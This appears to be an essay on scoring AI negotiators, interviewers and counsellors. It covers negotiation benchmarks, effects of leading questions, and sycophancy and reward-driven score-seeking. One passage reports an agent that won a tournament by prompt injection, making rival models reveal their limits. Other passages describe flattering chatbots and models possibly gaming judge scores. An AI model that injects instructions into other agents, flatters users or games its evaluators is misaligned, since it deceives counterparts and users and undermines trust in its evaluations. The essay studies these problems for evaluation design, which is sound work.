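| 60 | 70 | 10 | −0.50 |

In the second row she gets nearly all of the gain available from the deal, and in the last she pays more than the bicycle is worth to her.

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, can mislead just as badly, because it counts a deal at 99 the same as one at 61. If the seller's floor is 110, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal, which lowers the deal rate. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, report that leading models sometimes accept losing deals and fail to walk away when there is nothing to gain.

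A deal rate below 100% doesn't prove bad bargaining, because negotiators can fail to agree without either side making a mistake. Each side can gain by pretending that its limit is tighter than it is, and sometimes both hold out too long. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no set of trading rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidizes the trade or someone has to trade at a loss.

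Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models each played buyer and seller against all five. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so a remark such as "I might manage 80" did not count as an offer. In this tournament, the most successful model opened aggressively, conceded in measured steps, and had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer.

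The choice of score matters even more when developers train on it. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models, first on examples of negotiations and then by rewarding them for results. Training on the examples roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Training with rewards raised the deal rate again but lost some of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

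### How TERMS-Bench works

When two language models negotiate, the buyer may get a good result because it is skilful or because the seller is weak. TERMS-Bench (Zhang et al., May 2026) addresses this by making the other side a program. The AI negotiator plays either buyer or seller, and price is the only issue.

Before the first offer, the program draws a hidden type for the counterpart, consisting of a reservation value, an urgency level from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A fixed policy then chooses the counterpart's moves based on this type and the bargaining so far. GPT-5.2 puts the moves into words but does not influence prices or decisions.

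In each round, the AI negotiator sends a message, makes, accepts or rejects an offer, and reports what it believes about the counterpart's type. The counterpart responds to an offer by these rules:

1. If the offer is within its limit, it may accept. It is more likely to do so if the offer is good, if it is urgent, or if the deadline is near.
2. If the offer is beyond its limit and several rounds have passed, it may walk away.
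3. Otherwise it moves part of the way from its last price towards its reservation value, plus or minus some random noise. It never goes past that value.

Suppose the seller's floor is 60, its last price was 90, and it moves a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Without the noise, its next two prices are 84 and 79.2. These concessions are 6 and 4.8, and if each later one is also four-fifths of the one before, they add up to 30, which brings the price down to 60. A buyer who knew the rule could therefore work out the floor from two concessions. In the actual test this is harder because the fraction varies with urgency, stance and the buyer's own concessions, but the seller's prices still contain information about its floor.

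Every model plays the same 1,800 episodes. A third are infeasible, meaning the two limits don't overlap. A deal is possible in the other two thirds, and in half of those the counterpart is under extra time pressure. The counterparts come from six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the AI negotiator's behaviour and how much their messages reveal.

For the feasible episodes, the main score is surplus efficiency, the average share of the surplus that the model wins, with a failed negotiation counting as zero:

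surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share when there is a deal

GLM-5.1, for example, closed 95.1% of the feasible deals and took an average share of 0.721 in those it closed, so its surplus efficiency was 0.951 × 0.721 = 0.686. Any agreement in the infeasible episodes is an error.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a reference policy, the best way to bargain against this particular program. They could then ask why a model fell short of it, by rerunning the same episodes and telling the model more each time. The gains below are invented to show the method:

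| What the model knows | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Only the prices and messages | 20 |
| Also the correct probability of each possible type | 22 |
| Also the counterpart's actual type | 27 |
| Reference policy | 30 |

The model scores 10 points below the reference. It recovers 2 of those points when it is given the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would infer from the same evidence, so those 2 are a failure of inference. Another 5 come from uncertainty that remains even after perfect inference. The last 3 are a failure of control, because the model still bargains badly when it is given the other side's true interests.

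The real split for Claude Opus 4.6 was similar, at 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% control. For GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, control accounted for 98%. A large uncertainty share is only a mild criticism of a model, since even an ideal reasoner would not have the missing information.

### What it found

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three fixed rules. The best rule gave up 30% of the distance to its own limit with every offer. These are some of the results:

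| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share when there is a deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Best fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, so the deal rate hardly separates them. Their surplus efficiency ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. Doubao closed the most deals but won the least surplus of the twelve models. On a bicycle with a surplus of 40, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 7 more than Doubao per negotiation.

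In the infeasible episodes, Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal once in 600, and the other models never did. This is a much better record than Bergemann and colleagues describe, but the two tests used different models and rules. GLM-5.1 sometimes breached its own limit in these episodes, but it never reached a deal.

All 13 models won a smaller share when the counterpart's messages revealed its stance than when they revealed little, although a good human negotiator would hope to profit from such hints. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think the models concede too much to a friendly counterpart and respond badly to pressure.

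The models also learned little during the negotiation. Each round brought another price, but over ten rounds the error in their reported beliefs stayed flat or grew for every model except possibly GPT-4o-mini. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but only a middling share of the surplus. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of its gap to the reference policy. The models may be unable to use a good estimate of the other side's limit. Or their reported beliefs may have little to do with how they choose their offers, in which case the belief score is weak evidence of what they have understood.

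*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found an even wider gap between closing deals and profiting from them. Language models sold packages of optional extras for a car to simulated buyers. They knew each buyer's age band, income band and main use for the car, but not how much the buyer would pay, and they had at most five turns. Across 7,500 episodes, they closed more than 99% of the deals. The best model averaged a profit of $6,749, compared with $6,572 for a seller that acted at random and $14,774 for a simple rule that made gradual concessions. The simulated buyers accept any price up to their limit, so a seller that closes almost every deal is probably charging too little.

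In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models beat every fixed rule, but in PrefBench a fixed rule earned more than twice as much as the best model. The tests used different prompts, and PrefBench gives the model a fresh summary at each turn instead of the running conversation, which may have hurt its performance. Neither result shows how well language models negotiate in general.

### What the simulator can verify

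Zhang and colleagues describe the environment itself as the verifier, which is right for part of the score. Given both limits, anyone can confirm without a panel of experts that a buyer who paid 75 took 0.625 of the surplus, or that a seller who accepted 55 went below its own floor of 60.

The reference policy is less reliable because it depends on the counterpart's behaviour as well as its limit. A model that learned to add up shrinking concessions would do very well against the simulator. But a human seller might make one large concession and then refuse to move, or take offence at a low offer and stop replying. Zhang and colleagues say their reference is optimal only for the simulator and is not a standard for bargaining with people.

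The reference policy is approximate even within the simulator. The researchers computed it on a simplified version of the game, with a limited set of possible values. The three parts of a model's gap have to add up to 100%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 uncertainty came to 130%, which leaves about −31% for control. The negative figure means that, with the counterpart's type known, the model did better than the reference policy, which was supposed to be the best available.

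Eleven of the models were also tested on price histories for 831 Amazon products, and their ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.90). This is good evidence that the results don't depend on artificial prices. But the same program played the counterpart, so the test doesn't show whether the results hold against other kinds of opponent.

The test hardly measures how well an AI negotiator draws out hidden information. The published rules for accepting, conceding and walking away depend on prices, timing and the counterpart's type, and apparently not on anything the AI negotiator writes. A simulated patient with a good disclosure policy reveals useful information when asked the right question. Here, asking the seller why he is selling would achieve nothing, though in a real sale it might reveal that he is moving abroad on Friday.

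*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead compares agents in a supply-chain negotiation with a game-theoretic equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on while the other keeps to its own. The theory gives expected values for when the two sides should agree, on what kind of contract, and how they should divide the gains. This comparison is less arbitrary than one that depends on a hand-written opponent, but an equilibrium strategy is only sure to be the best one against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium too.

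Evaluators could run the same models against several simulated counterparts with quite different rules, and then against people. If the models' ranking stayed the same, the choice of simulator would matter much less.

### When there is more to trade than price

When price is the only issue, whatever the buyer gains, the seller loses. Most business negotiations involve several issues, and the two sides often care about them to different degrees. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the rent and the move-in date. The landlord values getting his way on the rent at 70 points and on the date at 30. The tenant values the rent at 30 and the date at 70.

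| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference on both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Landlord's rent, tenant's date | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling. The two can gain the extra 40 points only if they find out that their priorities differ, usually by asking questions and explaining themselves. An agent that is very good at hiding its interests may never find such a trade.

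An evaluator can score a negotiation as long as someone has written down in advance how many points each outcome is worth to each side. Value created is both sides' points added together, and value claimed is the points one side gets. But real tenants negotiating with a landlord have no such list. They may suggest something nobody had thought to include, such as painting the flat in return for a month's rent, or work out what they want only as they talk.

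### How the other side feels about it

Payoffs also don't measure how negotiators feel afterwards. In 2006, Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire on how negotiators feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship with the other side.

These feelings may matter longer than the terms do. A 2009 study by Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their jobs and pay a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of their terms made no apparent difference. This was a survey, not an experiment, so a considerate employer could have caused both the pleasant negotiation and the later satisfaction. Still, a company whose AI agent bargains hard with every new recruit would be unwise to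 judge the agent only by the salaries it negotiates.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) measured value claimed and value created in a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. The agents followed instructions written by 253 people from more than 50 countries, and each agent negotiated with all the others. One scenario concerned the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, had several issues and room for logrolling. The study also recorded the number of turns and the other agent's answers to the Subjective Value Inventory.

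The agent that claimed the most value did so through prompt injection. Its messages contained text written so that another model would obey it as an instruction, which made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. The agent then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever an opponent offered less than it had revealed it could. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for subjective value. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and protected its notes from prompt injection. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for subjective value, so an agent can evidently do well for its own side and still be rated highly by its opponents.

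Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth. Warm agents reached more deals, which earned them more points overall in the scenarios with several issues. In completed deals, however, they won fewer points than cold agents.

That advantage may be smaller with better models. Every agent in the tournament ran on GPT-4o-mini, which closed only 52% of feasible deals in TERMS-Bench. A model that already closes 99% has few breakdowns left to avoid, so warmth might hurt its results more than it helps. The instructions also were not randomly assigned, and people who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways.

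It is also unclear what it means for GPT-4o-mini to report how it feels about a deal. Its answers are effectively scores from a judge model that took part in the conversation. To check them, the researchers had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations with the agents and fill in the same inventory. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.54. This suggests that the AI ratings reflect something people also notice, but it leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

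### Honesty towards the other side

Payoff and satisfaction scores can't show whether the negotiator was honest. A buyer's agent that invents a rival offer can score the same 0.625 as one that waits patiently, and the deceived seller may still rate the conversation highly. To detect dishonesty, an evaluator has to compare what the agent wrote with what it knew.

*Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that act for employees and have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. The agents post messages on Slack and must agree on who will work on two pieces of software. Judge models label these messages, for example when an agent discloses a personal preference of the employee it represents. To limit false positives, the researchers run this judge three times and count a disclosure only if all three runs find it. Another judge identifies offers to trade favours using only the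 posted messages, and a further judge then examines the agent's reasoning before each offer.

If the seller asks for the buyer's maximum, the buyer's agent can keep it confidential without lying by declining to answer. A scoring system could therefore treat a false statement about the limit as a violation and accept a refusal, as long as the buyer has agreed to that rule.

Fairness is harder to score because people disagree about what it requires. A buyer's agent that drives the seller down to exactly 60 gets a perfect score on surplus efficiency, even though the seller gains nothing from the deal. Some clients want that result, but others have to keep working with the seller and may prefer a deal that benefits both sides.

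### Agents that bargain for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in negotiations over real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting its owner. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

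The researchers also ran three other markets with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing the same item across markets avoids much of the problem with raw prices, because the lowest price the owner would accept stays the same. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12, but they may be somewhat too large as a measure of bargaining skill, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

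The participants' opinions hardly reflected this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred Opus, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%. People may also have cared less about a few dollars than about getting rid of an old bicycle. Even so, the experiment suggests that clients' satisfaction is a poor check on whether an agent got them a good price, because they rarely see the deal a better agent would have made.

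A price-only score would also have penalised some agents for following instructions. One participant asked Claude to be nice and not to haggle, since the buyers would be colleagues. Such instructions had little effect on prices, though. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it paid no less.

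Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found in another experiment in 2025 that the person giving the instructions mattered more. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that people's personality traits affected how their agents behaved, and that results varied more than usual. Anthropic acknowledges that the findings are in tension. Its own sample was volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, which may have limited how much hard bargaining could gain.

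A negotiator has to find out what its own client wants as well as what the other side will accept. One Project Deal agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents' interviews with their owners lasted less than ten minutes, and this owner's evidently didn't reveal that he didn't need another snowboard. TERMS-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can learn what its client wants, because it gives the agent its reservation value as a number.

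Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well an agent could learn a person's preferences from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on their behalf. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and the researchers compared each employee's ranking with the agent's. The two agreed about which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

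Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An evaluator could cover the whole task by combining the two approaches. The agent would interview a client and then negotiate against a counterpart with known limits, and the evaluator would score the deal against preferences the client had privately recorded beforehand.

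## Can an AI system shape the answer it is scored against?

If a client writes down her preferences before an AI agent interviews her, the interview can't affect what she wrote. Few of the tests described so far have that protection. An AI interviewer draws out the replies that psychologists later read to check its diagnosis, and an AI counsellor talks for weeks to the client whose PHQ-9 answers are then used to measure its success. Either system could improve its score by changing what the person reports, without understanding or helping her any better.

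### Symptoms that come from the question

A small change in how an AI system words a question can be enough to change the answer it is scored against. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes interviews with 40 people about their headaches. Those asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and if so how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked the same question with "occasionally" reported 0.7. Each set of answers looks ordinary on its own, so nobody reading a single transcript could tell that the wording had affected the answer.

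The wording of a question can also keep a patient from reporting a symptom. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) analysed 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts in British psychiatric clinics. Three-quarters of the psychiatrists' questions invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients said no to 66% of these questions, but to 43% of those that invited a "yes".

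*Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much wider gap in filmed emergency department assessments of people who had come in because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Patients disclosed self-harm in reply to 8% of the questions that invited a "no" and 65% of those that invited a "yes". The wording wasn't randomized, so clinicians may have invited a "yes" more often when they sensed that a patient was at risk. But in the earlier study, psychiatrists were no more likely to use yes-inviting questions with patients who had reported more suicidal thoughts, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

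The word "any" in a question makes people more likely to answer "no". An AI interviewer that asks "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" may therefore get a "no" from someone who has them.

Suggestion can add symptoms too. In *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (2020), 80 people rated their everyday symptoms and then received feedback from a computer program that supposedly analysed their answers but had raised two of the ratings by two points. Forty-nine people accepted both changes, and 35 of them made up explanations for the inflated scores. When they filled in the checklist again, their ratings of those two symptoms rose sharply, while their other ratings rose only moderately. An AI interviewer could easily do something similar by accident. If a patient mentions a few bad nights and the AI sums this up as "so you've been sleeping badly most nights", she may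 agree.

Milder hints may also shape people's answers. *Symptom self reports are susceptible to misinformation* describes an experiment in which 50 students were falsely told that a slight majority of their peers regularly had certain symptoms. On a second questionnaire, their ratings fell for other symptoms but not for the ones they had been misled about. Interviewers often make similar remarks to put patients at ease.

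An interviewer that agrees with everything is especially risky. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a car that the robbers never had. People who answered a chatbot that praised and elaborated on their replies later remembered 36% of the false details as real, compared with 22% for people who answered on a form and 11% for people who had not been questioned. The researchers had told the chatbot to agree, so the experiment shows that a flattering interviewer can create false memories, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary interviewers do.

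Some self-reports seem harder to influence than others. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to workshops on ADHD or on sleep. A week later, those who had heard about ADHD were more inclined to believe they had it, but their reported symptoms had not changed. After an AI has discussed a diagnosis with someone, an evaluator should therefore trust her opinion of what the diagnosis is less than her account of how she has been sleeping.

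### Preferences that form along the way

A false symptom report can at least conflict with what happened. A stated preference is harder to check, because the person may not have had a preference before someone asked.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. Of the 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

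If people had looked up a ranking in their heads, choosing and pricing should have given the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people work out an answer when they need one, and that the form of the question affects what they attend to. Setting a price draws their attention to the amount they could win, while choosing leads them to give more weight to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

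The woman who is undecided about her marriage is in a similar position. She might sincerely confirm opposite preferences depending on whether a counsellor asks what she would miss if she left or what she would regret if she stayed. Writing down her preference beforehand wouldn't help, since she doesn't have one yet. The bets in the experiment were close in value, and people with firm views are presumably harder to sway, but they are also less likely to ask a counsellor what to do.

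*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### Feeling helped

A warm or flattering system can also earn good ratings without helping the person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One readily endorsed the user's actions, about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, and the other did not. After eight turns, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

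Nobody independently established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. But in two companion experiments, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and flattery had larger effects in the same direction.

*What Users Cannot See* measures how much a reply comforts the user separately from how much it agrees with them. GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two judge models scored nine behaviours in each reply, and a factor analysis sorted these into three groups: soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing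 with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame). The table shows how the two roles changed the replies, in standard deviations.

| Compared with no instructions | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more comforting, but the friend agreed more and the therapist offered more alternatives. Members of the public hardly noticed the difference. When 94 American adults rated a sample of the replies, they gave the friend 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78. They also missed 40% of the endorsements that two clinically trained experts had both marked.

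The experts are a weak reference here. Their agreement was only 0.40 on endorsing, against 0.69 on reframing, and the 60% detection rate comes from only 30 cases. The two roles also differed by only about a third of a standard deviation on endorsing, so large differences in the ratings were unlikely. Expert judgment also does not settle whether endorsement did any harm. Someone whose employer has cheated her may need to hear that she is right to be angry, and the study did not measure effects on the people who wrote the posts.

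Cheng's participants preferred the flattering chatbot, whereas these raters were roughly indifferent. One likely reason is that Cheng's participants heard about their own quarrels, while the raters read replies to strangers. If so, panels of paid raters will underestimate how much real users like agreement.

Regular use isn't proof of benefit either. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

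### More skill can make it worse

Better interviewing would fix a clumsy question, but it won't stop flattery. Raising someone's satisfaction takes skill, and a more capable system will be better at it. The system could use that skill to help the person or to raise its score, so this is a problem of alignment as well as capability. Training can produce score-seeking behaviour even if the system doesn't intend it.

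Training on a score rewards whatever raises it. Suppose a simulated patient reveals a hidden fact whenever the interviewer has just sympathised with her. An interviewer that says "that sounds really hard" before every question gets the fact from 85% of simulated patients but only 50% of real ones, who soon find it mechanical. Another interviewer adapts to each patient and gets the fact from 70% of simulated patients and 65% of real ones. An evaluator who tests both on the simulator will choose the wrong interviewer once, while a developer who trains a model on the simulator will repeatedly push it towards sympathising before every question.

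User ratings can have the same effect. If people prefer agreement, training a model on their ratings will make it more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues point out that engagement figures also reward agreement.

### A model trained on simulated patients

The psychiatric intake model that Schmidgall and colleagues described in October 2026 is a good test of how much this matters. They built it by training Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. For each training case, the model held several conversations with a simulated patient whose mood and openness changed after every message. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the conversations, and training made the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

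The average rubric score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 out of 1 on the 127 simulated cases the team had kept out of training. The share of interviews that missed at least one critical question fell from 97% to 61%. In 256 further cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model failed to treat an emergency as urgent 13% of the time, down from 31%.

The gains also held, up to a point, when psychiatrists played the patients. Other psychiatrists scored the trained version higher in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews and considered its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for the untrained version. So the model had learned more than the simulator's quirks. However, no real patients took part, and the psychiatrists playing them followed the same kind of disclosure rules as the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle a patient who withholds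 information for reasons the rules don't cover.

The size of the improvement depended heavily on who played the patient and who did the scoring. The table shows the average gain on the same 60 cases, divided by how much the gain varied from case to case.

| Patient | Scorer | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Judge model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Judge model | 2.11 |

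A more consistent scorer produces a larger figure even if it has no bias, which could explain some of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because the judge's average gain before this adjustment also grew, from 0.21 to 0.34, when simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists. The chat interface changed at the same time and may have contributed.

The judge came from the same model family, Gemini, as the model that had guided the training. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, the gain over the 127 cases shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on the study's overall measure, which also counts safety failures. Luna may use a narrower range of scores, but the gain would also shrink if the trained model had partly learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly.

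This looks most likely for rapport. Gemini's score for alliance and communication went from 0.32 to 0.83, the largest rise in any category. The psychiatrists who read the transcripts of the 60 pairs saw improvement on 17 of 18 clinical skills, all except fostering the relationship. The psychiatrists who had played the patients were more positive and ticked 82% of the good communication habits on a checklist, up from 65%. The model had evidently picked up many of the things considerate interviewers do, but it is much less certain that patients would trust it more.

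The simulator's results also didn't show which cases training had helped with. The gain on each case with simulated patients was almost unrelated to the gain psychiatrists saw (a correlation of 0.09). Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, so some of that mismatch is noise. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulation can be used to rank models but not to measure how much they differ. They warn that a model rewarded for getting past a patient's guardedness might discover "manipulative conversational shortcuts".

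### Defences

Suggestions can last, so re-interviewing a person may not reveal whether an AI interviewer shaped their answers, even if the second interviewer asks neutral questions and hasn't seen the transcript. In one of Loftus's experiments, students watched a film of a car accident, and some were then asked how fast the car was going when it passed a barn that wasn't in the film. A week later, 17% of those students said they had seen a barn, compared with 3% of students whose question didn't mention one.

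Even a neutral question can affect later answers. In another experiment, students said yes to 29% of questions about things that an earlier question had falsely implied were there, compared with 16% when the earlier question had only asked whether the thing was there and 8% when nobody had mentioned it.

The evaluator therefore needs a comparison group that never talked to the AI. If a clinician interviews both groups without knowing which is which, and the AI's group reports more past highs, the AI has changed what people report. It may have revived true memories or planted false ones, and the clinician can't tell which from the interview.

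Records that the AI had no chance to influence can sometimes be used to check the answer. If a woman says she slept three hours a night for a week and started two businesses, the businesses may have registration dates and her phone may have logged her sleep. The evaluator can also ask her sister what happened, provided the sister hasn't yet heard the AI's version. These checks work much better for events than for moods, and no record will show whether a woman in a difficult marriage really wants to leave.

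Developers should keep some simulators and judges out of training. These should come from other model families and use disclosure rules written by another team. They become less independent with repeated use. A developer who tests 20 versions on a held-out simulator and releases the best has begun to train on it, only more slowly. Some held-out judges should be people, because language models share many tendencies, which makes agreement between two model judges weaker evidence than it seems.

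Waiting helps the good feeling from a pleasant conversation fade but does less for false memories. A week after the robbery video, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot still remembered 37% of the false details as real. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* covers a much longer delay. Researchers told 213 soldiers about a made-up event during their deployment, and all of them said at the time they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 26% reported that they had.

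Preventing this influence may be easier than detecting it. In the ADHD experiment, some participants first heard a ten-minute explanation of how expecting a disorder can lead people to see ordinary experiences as symptoms. This halved the workshop's effect immediately and removed it within a week. An AI interviewer could give a similar warning, but everyone in the trial was healthy, so Sandra and colleagues could not tell whether such a warning would also discourage people who have the disorder.

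For preferences, the best available check may be to ask the person again after she has had time to reflect away from the AI. The woman could reread the conversation, hear the strongest case for the other choice, and say a month later whether she stands by her decision. Her answer should count because it is her life, but it doesn't prove that the AI helped. People readily defend views that someone else has given them, as the 35 people did when they explained their invented symptom scores.

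### Isn't counselling supposed to change people?

A counsellor who never changed a client's beliefs would be useless. Cognitive behavioural therapy exists to change beliefs, and in *What Users Cannot See* the therapist role did more reframing than the friend role. An evaluator who treated every change of mind as contamination would reward a friend who always agrees.

This objection is right, so the evaluator has to look at how the change came about. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. An evaluator can test for this by varying the quality of the AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when its justifications were bad, which suggests that they were weighing the argument. If clients changed their minds just as often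 when an AI counsellor gave poor reasons in the same warm tone, the reasons were probably not what persuaded them.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, so the test is whether the influence still works once the person knows about it. Telling people only that an AI wrote the reply doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from working. In one of Cheng's experiments, flattery worked equally well whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Telling them that the reply was meant to flatter would have been a better test, but nobody did.

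Warmth is a hard case for both definitions. A good counsellor's kindness helps people without giving them reasons, and often without their noticing, yet few would call it manipulation. It may be more useful to ask where a system's influence leads. An evaluator could write pairs of simulated clients who describe the same marriage, with one leaning towards leaving and the other towards staying. A system that flatters will agree with both. A system that serves its operator might steer both towards whichever choice keeps them subscribed. The direction of a good counsellor's influence should depend on the facts of the marriage, such as whether the husband is violent.
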